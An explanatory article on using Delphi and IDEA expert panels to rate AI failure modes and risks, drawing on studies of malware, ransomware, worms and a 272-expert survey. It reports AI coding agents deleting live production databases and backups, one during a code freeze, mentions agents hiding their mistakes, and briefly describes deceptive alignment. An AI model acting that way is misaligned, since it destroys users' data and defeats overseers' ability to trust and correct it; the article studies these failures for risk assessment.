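# Structured expert elicitation for identifying AI failure modes across regions, disciplines and languages

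## What is structured expert elicitation, and why use it to judge AI failure modes?

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting specialists' judgements and combining them by a procedure fixed in advance and open to inspection. Governments and researchers use it when a decision cannot wait for better data. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) traces formal elicitation methods to systems theory and decision analysis around the middle of the twentieth century. One of the first was the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers over several rounds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency have since used expert elicitation, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists it as standard in high-stakes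 fields such as nuclear regulation.

Researchers now apply structured expert elicitation to AI, usually to find out which failure modes deserve attention first.

### Failure modes

In safety engineering, a failure mode is the specific manner in which a system departs from its intended function. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI, where it needs a slightly broader definition. Here, a failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or its use, goes wrong and causes harm. The words "or its use" cover many cases. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found harm more often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse than alongside defects in the model. In one incident, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app, which worked as intended, to make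 fake nude pictures of female classmates.

Three examples show the range of failure modes. The first is an AI coding agent that deletes live data. In April 2026, such an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). By the founder's account, reported in ITPro, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, hit a mismatched credential, and tried to fix the problem with a command that deleted live infrastructure. Nine months earlier, an agent from the company Replit had wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the running system (Fortune, 2025). These two events are incidents of one failure mode, a type of failure that may have thousands of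 incidents or none so far.

A second failure mode is when a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a relationship of several months with a persona on the platform Character.AI. Every message in such a conversation may look harmless on its own, so checking one output at a time can miss the problem.

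The third, caste bias, appears mainly in one region. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models with questions about two people whose identity the text only hinted at, for instance by mentioning that one wears a janeu, the sacred thread of a Brahmin. When the text gives no basis for choosing between the two, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks one anyway is relying on a stereotype. Of the six dimensions tested, caste showed the most severe bias and gender the least. Showing the models worked examples of fair answers cut this implicit bias by 79% overall, but caste bias remained four times as high as bias on any other dimension. Earlier tests of implicit bias had left out caste. The team recruited ten people in India to check the caste cues, because few people elsewhere would recognise them, and used a global pool of annotators for the other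 cues.

### Naming and rating

A panel can have two quite different jobs: naming failure modes that nobody has listed, and rating how likely and severe the listed ones are.

Engineers have long separated naming failure modes from rating them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail, with causes and effects, and its extension, FMECA, adds a ranking by criticality. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) works through an AI example. The component is the training meant to align a system with human wishes, and the failure mode is deceptive alignment, where the system only appears to share those wishes because training rewarded outputs that trick human reviewers. For the FMECA ranking, the paper rates this failure mode as catastrophic in severity and low but non-zero in occurrence, with almost no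 chance of detection, which puts it near the top of the list.

Elicitation is used for both jobs outside AI too. Knol and colleagues describe one elicitation used to find concerns about genetically modified crops that might be missing from existing risk assessments, and another used to get numbers from experts for a model of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing.

When experts name failure modes, one panellist who has seen a failure mode is enough to put it on the list, even if forty colleagues have never seen it. When they rate failure modes, every panellist's number affects the result. Rating also can't make up for an incomplete list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated a fixed set of 24 risks, which allows a clean comparison among those 24 but gives no estimate for any others.

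Failure modes are harder to name for AI than for reactors or aircraft. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound their failure modes beforehand, while a general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended environments and can fail in ways nobody listed in advance. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) argues that expert risk assessments miss harms outside the experts' professional experience, some of which only users or affected communities see, and that these assessments concentrate on the Global North.

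### Why incident records and benchmarks leave the ranking open

It would be better to rank failure modes by counting actual incidents. Two large public collections record them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents at the time and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports.

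A harm must pass six steps before it appears in either database. Somebody must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it; then the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Harms can be lost at every step, and these losses multiply. A US chatbot that produces something shocking and goes viral will probably be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, lists among its limitations that incident databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large English-speaking AI companies.

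The chatbot example shows how wide the gap can be between recorded incidents and actual failures. Mengesha and colleagues found three individual US cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general trend stories. From usage figures, they estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million US conversations that year. A bad reply is far less serious than a death, and the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the database would still give almost no idea of how common the failure is.

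Counts can also mislead about whether a failure is becoming more common. By the same estimates, the bad conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. A raw count combines the effects of how often a system fails, how many people use it, and how interested journalists are in the story.

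Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, as evidence of whether a capability exists, but poor evidence of how likely its use is or how serious the consequences would be. For example, the damage from a model that can write malware depends on who uses it, what they attack and how well the target is defended. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of AI developers' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for capabilities but don't measure the risk itself.

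Some harms, such as an AI catastrophe, have not happened yet, so nobody can check a model of them against past cases the way an actuary checks a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues observe that waiting for the outcomes that would validate a risk model defeats the purpose of having one.

Experts fill this gap, which is a limited one. Mengesha and colleagues rank expert elicitation third in their order of evidence, after direct measurement and estimates from partial sources, and would rather give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Jackson and colleagues add that experts also struggle when they have no data to start from, and that relying heavily on them may simply move the uncertainty into the experts' judgement. This objection is fair, but it also applies to every alternative that depends on judgement, including an official's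 private hunch. Knol and colleagues sensibly claim only that elicitation gives a temporary summary of limited knowledge, good enough to act on until research improves it. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

### From committee to panel

Experts already advise governments without structured elicitation. In an unstructured committee, a chair invites well-known people, the most senior speaks early, and the minutes record "serious concern". Nobody can tell afterwards whether "serious" meant 5% or 50%, or who disagreed. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found similar habits in conservation, where assessments of the Great Barrier Reef mostly used categories from "Very Good" to "Very Poor". *Expert Status and Performance* explains that structured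 questioning aims to reduce overconfidence, anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears) and the influence of dominant individuals.

Hemming and colleagues studied the reef using the IDEA protocol, a method related to Delphi whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

The team emailed 305 candidates found through a marine science conference, professional networks and recommendations. Of these, 76 took part and were randomly assigned to eight groups. The team sought some people without expert standing because years of experience, self-rating and peer recommendation have often been poor guides to who judges well, and relying on them tends to produce panels of similar people.

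The participants then answered 14 questions about things that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef. Each person privately gave a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. In the feedback stage, participants saw how their estimates compared with other people's and discussed the evidence and any wording they had read differently. Each person then gave a second private estimate, which did not have to agree with anyone else's.

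Scoring experts means comparing their answers with the truth. On the reef the team could wait for the measurements, but for many AI questions the answer won't be known for years, if ever. To score experts anyway, organisers can add seed questions, whose answers they already know or soon will. For example, they might ask what share of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published a figure of about 0.15% in October 2025, so an expert who says 5% is too high by a factor of more than thirty.

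A set of such questions can show an expert's calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often things happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% probability occur. Similarly, if an expert gives 80% intervals for ten quantities, about eight should contain the true value. Very wide intervals almost always contain the true value but aren't useful, so Hemming and colleagues also scored informativeness, meaning how narrow the intervals were. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* outlines Roger Cooke's protocol, which gives more weight in the final answer to experts who do better on the known quantities.

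That final answer comes from pooling, which means combining several estimates into one. A group can pool its estimates by talking until it agrees, or the organisers can combine them with a formula. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* points out that using a formula removes the pressure to reach consensus. In the reef study, pooled group estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved on the first.

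There is less evidence to guide the detailed choices of method. In health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost all of these choices. Elicitation is also expensive to do well, which is the main weakness that *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* lists in its account of the European Food Safety Authority's methods.

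### One panel, two answers

Even the simplest way of pooling expert estimates involves a choice, such as whether to use the mean or the median. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that failure mode A causes a major disaster within five years at 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 18.3% and the median is 10%. If all three give 12% for failure mode B, then A ranks above B by the mean but below it by the median.

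| Failure mode | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 40% | 18.3% | 10% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A is the greater worry if we take the mean of the estimates, but B is if we take the median, even though the experts' views and the evidence are the same. A government that funds work on every failure mode with more than a 10% chance of disaster would fund work on A under one rule but not the other.

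One expert can shift the mean more than the median. If the third expert went up from 40% to 80%, the mean would rise to 31.7% and the median would stay at 10%. That is a good reason to use the median if the third expert is careless or likes attention, but not if they are the only one who works where the failure happens, such as the one Indian researcher on a panel about caste bias. We can't distinguish these cases from the estimates alone. Seed questions may help if they test the relevant knowledge.

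### Where region, discipline and language come in

Region, discipline and language can all affect the result before anyone averages the answers. Organisers invite people through their own contacts, who cluster in certain countries and fields, and an invitation in English deters some people who have much to contribute. The questions also carry assumptions. A question about unfair lending assumes a particular country's banks and laws, an engineer and a lawyer may mean different things by "failure", and a word like "likely" may not keep its strength in translation.

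During feedback, panellists argue from cases they know, which are mostly local. Panellists from the largest discipline have the most say over what counts as a good reason, and fluent writers persuade others more easily. Region, discipline and language can also distort scoring. Seed questions taken from American records partly test familiarity with America, people from fields that use probabilities every day start with an advantage, and someone reading in a second language can lose marks by misreading the question.

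Averaging experts' judgments cancels errors only when the errors point in different directions. Experts who follow the same national news, trained in the same field or read only English-language reports tend to err in the same direction, so pooling their judgments does not remove the shared error.

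## How does a Delphi panel work?

Averaging leaves each expert's estimate as it was, errors included. Delphi gives experts a chance to correct their estimates first.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to 167 to 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus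 of a group of experts. Nobody could check the bomb estimates against the truth, so we don't know whether they became more accurate as the experts moved closer to agreement.

### The rounds, step by step

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four features that define a Delphi: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical average as the group's answer. Organisers vary almost everything else. A full Delphi on AI failure modes would go roughly as follows.

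The organisers start by wording the question, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% still agreed when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings in their community. "How likely is a serious accident with an AI agent?" has the same problem, because each panellist will imagine a different accident. Asking "Will an AI agent delete a hospital's patient records before the end of 2027 and leave the hospital without them for at least 24 hours?" leaves much less room for interpretation.

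In the first round of a classic Delphi panel, each panellist writes down the failure modes they think matter, rather than rating a prepared list. The organisers then merge the answers into one list. Suppose one panellist writes "agent deletes live data", another "agent uses credentials it shouldn't have", and a third "agent hides its mistakes". Merging all three into "unreliable agents" would lose information that a safety engineer would need, but keeping every variant would make the list too long to rate carefully. It helps to send the merged list back so that panellists can object if their item has disappeared into a broader one.

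Panellists then rate each item, for example by probability and severity. Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies where possible ("of 1,000 hospitals using such agents, how many...?") because people handle them better than probabilities of single events. In one experiment they cite, students were overconfident about individual quiz answers but accurate when they estimated how many they had got right in total. Asking also for the probability that the event will not happen is a simple consistency check, since the two answers should add up to 100%.

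The organisers then give the panel feedback on its answers. Suppose seven panellists put the chance of the hospital accident at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The organisers report the median, 10%, and the interquartile range, 5% to 20%, which contains the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting anyone outside that range to defend or reconsider their answer. The panellist at 60% might explain that record systems in their country's hospitals give every agent administrator access because the software offers no narrower setting. The panellist at 2% might point to nightly backups.

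Everyone now rates again in private. If the new answers are 5%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 50%, the median has risen to 15% and the interquartile range has narrowed to 10–20%. The panellist who knew about administrator access has barely changed their answer but has led the others to change theirs.

The organisers stop when answers are stable from one round to the next. Stable answers can still be far apart, and Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to run more rounds just to force agreement among people who have good reasons to differ. They suggest that three structured rounds are usually enough, but the evidence is thin. One study found that quality rose until the fourth round, and another found that accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. Panellists also drop out after each round. If the impatient ones leave, the final average may shift even though nobody has changed their mind.

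### An open first round or a fixed list

Most organisers skip the open round and begin with their own list, as Saeri and colleagues did with 24 AI risks. This saves months, makes the results easier to compare with other studies, and spares the organisers from merging hundreds of overlapping answers.

The drawback is that the results do not show any failure mode that the list's compilers left out. If the list has an item for "discrimination" but none for caste bias, a panellist who worries about caste bias can only rate the general item highly, which then looks like strong concern about discrimination of every sort. Rowe and Wright see value in an open round because it lets panellists avoid questions they find unbalanced, incomplete or irrelevant, but they note that experiments on Delphi have almost never included one. The evidence on accuracy below therefore concerns rating, and we can learn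 very little from it about how well Delphi panels find new failure modes.

The two jobs also call for different panel sizes. For rating, Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts, and the few experiments that compared panels of 3 to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy. Finding rare failure modes takes more people. Suppose 5% of specialists have seen a particular failure mode. A randomly chosen panel of *n* people includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 people and 92% for 50. But a panel of any size will include none of them if they all work in a country from which the organisers invited nobody.

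One weakness of an open round is that panellists forget things. A sensible compromise is to ask them for failure modes first and show them an existing list afterwards. That way, the list doesn't influence their first answers, but they can still use it to add what they missed.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues used on the Great Barrier Reef, keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets experts talk to one another between estimates. Hanea, McBride and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that Delphi's written exchanges make misunderstandings hard to clear up. If two panellists have read "failure" differently, they will not find out from a table of medians, but they might from a five-minute conversation. Discussion does reduce anonymity, because people who argue for an estimate in a meeting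 usually reveal that it is theirs. The protocol limits this problem by keeping the second estimate strictly anonymous, so that nobody has to give in publicly or defend a position to save face. It also drops the aim of consensus and lets the organisers choose the pooling formula.

The protocol's other distinctive feature is its question format. For a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups that would attempt a certain attack in a year, the expert answers four questions:

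1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the bounds first because people who start with a best estimate tend to anchor on it and give ranges that are too narrow. Starting with the bounds makes them consider how the number could be very low or very high before they choose a best estimate. The fourth question lets experts state how confident they are in their range. Asking everyone for a 90% range instead would require them to judge how wide that range should be, which most people do badly.

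For the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the fourth question. Hanea and colleagues admit that the bounds are then harder to interpret. If somebody puts the chance of an event between 10% and 30%, the range can't be shown to be wrong, whether or not the event happens. They keep the bounds mainly because setting them improves thinking about the best estimate.

### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

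Two simpler alternatives to Delphi are averaging the estimates of people who never interact and holding a meeting. Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than simple averaging, two in which it was less accurate and two with no substantial difference. Delphi did better than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies and worse in one. Two other studies were ties, and in one the better method depended on the task.

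The score of 12 to two looks weaker on closer inspection. Only five of the 12 studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In five more, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The other two found gains only under certain conditions. In one, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is a limitation for anyone trying to predict whether a failure mode will ever cause a disaster. In the other, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions.

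Most of these experiments also tested a simplified Delphi. The panellists were often students, the questions came from almanacs (the diameter of Jupiter, for instance), and the feedback was often just an average. Rowe and Wright argue that such experiments understate what a properly run Delphi can do. They may be right, but these simplifications also mean that we have few direct tests of the panels governments convene, where specialists answer questions whose answers nobody can look up.

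*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which RAND itself published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and argued for replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Given the later experiments, that is too harsh a judgement of Delphi's accuracy, at least when panellists know the subject. But a review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. These studies don't show that an organiser would lose anything by choosing IDEA, or another procedure with private estimates and an exchange of reasons.

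### Learning or conformity

Estimates nearly always move closer together in a Delphi. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported pronounced convergence in most of RAND's experiments. Critics suspect that panellists are simply conforming. Even an anonymous panellist may feel uneasy at being far from the median and move towards it, although the median alone gives them no reason to change their estimate.

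When panellists' answers converge, their mean can move towards the truth or away from it, depending on who changes their answer. Suppose the true value is 20 and four panellists answer 20, 20, 40 and 60, for a mean of 35. If the two who are wrong move to the mean, the answers become 20, 20, 35 and 35, and the new mean of 27.5 is closer to the truth. If the two who are right move to the mean instead, the answers become 35, 35, 40 and 60, which are also closer together, but the mean rises to 42.5.

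Rowe and Wright tested this in a 1996 experiment. Some panellists simply answered again in later rounds, some saw the group's means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. When they changed their forecasts, they tended to move towards the truth, while the other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. The panellists who were most accurate at the start also changed their forecasts least, as we would expect if panellists were learning.

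In two studies from the 1980s, however, people who answered again without any feedback did at least as well as Delphi panellists. Some of the improvement in a Delphi panel may therefore come from thinking twice rather than from learning from others. Rowe and Wright reply that such studies have usually given panellists only averages as feedback, although one of these two did include some written arguments. Panellists may also hold firm because they are confident, whether or not they are right. One study found that confident panellists changed their answers less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link in their own data.

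Conformity is a real danger when panellists see only averages, and a smaller one when they exchange reasons. Exchanging reasons can help only if somebody knows something that the others don't. In an experiment where all panellists had the same information, Delphi was no more accurate than averaging. A panel of AI researchers who have read the same papers and followed the same incidents is in much the same position, however many rounds it goes through.

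### Malware: the Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals write malware. They drew on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully if this were the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. They told the experts to assume that the chance without AI was 25%.

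 That figure came from professional forecasters in a separate study.

The answers stay useful for longer when the question refers to an exercise instead of a named model. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up which exercises it solves and find the matching estimate.

The team invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left the two-hour workshop halfway through, and the team excluded two more who had misread the question. That left five people's estimates for the harder exercises. The experts worked in two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

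With the models of the time, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35%. For a model able to solve even the hardest exercises, they put it at 40–65%. The width of that second range comes largely from a disagreement between the two groups, and the individual estimates in the paper's appendix show how it developed. These are the answers for an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours:

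| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups' means from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot, while Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than any exercise. Both groups had the same materials, and either one alone would have appeared to have reached a consensus. Five people are too few to prove anything general, but organisers with enough experts would do well to run two groups and compare them.

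Murray and colleagues report other problems. Some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Experts also disagreed about whether the model could solve an exercise once or every time, and asked how well defended the target was.

### Ransomware: the human panel behind one of nine models

In December 2025, a larger project from the same organisation, SaferAI, produced nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, ranging from simple phishing to state espionage (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts gave estimates for only one model, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays). For the other eight, the team used estimates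 from a language model simulating experts.

The ransomware model has ten factors, including the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do. Each factor needs an estimate at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 sets of best guesses, ranges and reasons per expert before the second round. To reduce the work, the team left out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Experts made their estimates alone, met online to discuss their differences, and then estimated again alone. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion.

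The team turned each expert's answers into curves showing how likely that expert considered each value. For quantities, they used a curve whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are its ends and *m* is the most likely value. If an expert's curve for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 90 and peaks at 20, its mean is (10 + 80 + 90)/6 = 30. The mean is above the expert's best guess because the range extends further above 20 than below it. A computer then drew an expert at random, took values for all the factors from that expert's curves, calculated the total damage, and repeated this many times. Every expert was equally likely to be drawn, so all had equal weight, but this method kept a dissenter's whole view of the attack together instead of averaging it away factor by factor.

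The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, where their estimates spread further apart as the AI became more capable. Part of this difference may arise because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation may mean that an expert is overconfident or knows something the group doesn't.

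Organisers should read the raw data to catch odd answers. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Worms: a survey without a second look

A computer worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied worms that destroy or lock up data. They estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked how much the risk would grow if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop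 "elite exploits" within three months. These exploits take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything.

The organizers invited 33 people. In the first wave, in summer 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, the number of superforecasters was again 13, but only four experts took part. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so one person can shift it noticeably.

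Respondents estimated how capable and how willing each of five classes of attacker would be. Multiplying the two gives the probability *p* that a class launches a major attack within a year, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. For example, with two classes at 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If an attack cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures themselves. On this model, the AI capability in question would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled.

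Halstead and Righetti did not run a Delphi, though they suggest one for future work. Their respondents could not discuss their estimates or revise them after seeing other people's reasons. A Delphi would have been particularly useful because respondents disagreed widely about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Without an exchange of reasons, it is hard to tell whether some respondents knew facts that others lacked.

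Respondents also estimated when AI would reach the capability in question. The median estimate was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved much better at developing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

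## What did a 272-expert Delphi study of AI risks find, and who took part?

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about a wide range of AI risks, from scams to job losses, whereas the malware, ransomware and worm studies each asked a small group about one kind of attack. Saeri's team ran the three-round Delphi from September to November 2025, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and published the results in June 2026. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

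### The list of risks

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers have collected from published frameworks. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) describes an earlier version with over 700 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 categories. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 categories. The categories range from unfair discrimination and loss of privacy to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

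Most categories are much broader than a single failure mode. For example, "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf AI tool. Saeri and colleagues accepted the breadth because finer categories would have made the survey too long.

The categories also overlap. According to the paper, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", although its supplement describes the list as designed to avoid overlap. Panellists sometimes put the same failure mode in different categories. Two of them brought up suicides linked to chatbots, one under loss of human agency and the other under competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. These suicides could also fit under "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition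 includes emotional dependence on AI. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how worried the panel was about chatbots that encourage self-harm.

Panellists also disagreed about how to rate a risk that leads to harm through other risks, so two experts could agree on all the facts and still give it very different ratings. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because bad governance leads to unsafe AI systems. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences belonged under other headings. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

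### How the experts answered

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 people for each one. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The definitions covered ten types of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
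|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

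Some of these equivalents are odd. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of $10,000, and a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. That gap appeared when the team raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

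Experts gave answers for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team kept the second description short to avoid steering answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

In the second and third rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous comments, along with an AI-generated summary. The survey filled in their previous answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Some people changed their minds. One panellist, after reading the comments, raised their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly". But Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the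 panel's answers changed overall between rounds, so we can't judge whether the exchange of reasons made much difference.

### The most severe risks

To rank the risks, the team calculated a mean severity from 1 to 5. Suppose an expert puts 5% on negligible harm, 10% on minor, 35% on substantial, 30% on severe and 20% on catastrophic. The mean is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5. These are the five risks with the highest means under business as usual:

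| Risk | Experts who claimed to know it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
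| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The means are so close that the order within the top five is almost meaningless. Mean severity is also a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. An expert who splits the points evenly between substantial and severe harm also produces a mean of 3.5, while giving catastrophe no chance. AI misalignment, where AI systems act against human goals or values, missed the top five even though experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than the 12.8% they gave false information, which made the top five.

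The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the panel at random from its own members many times and measuring how much the average changes. This shows how much the result depends on which of these people happened to answer, but not how a panel from different countries or professions would have answered, or whether the estimates are right.

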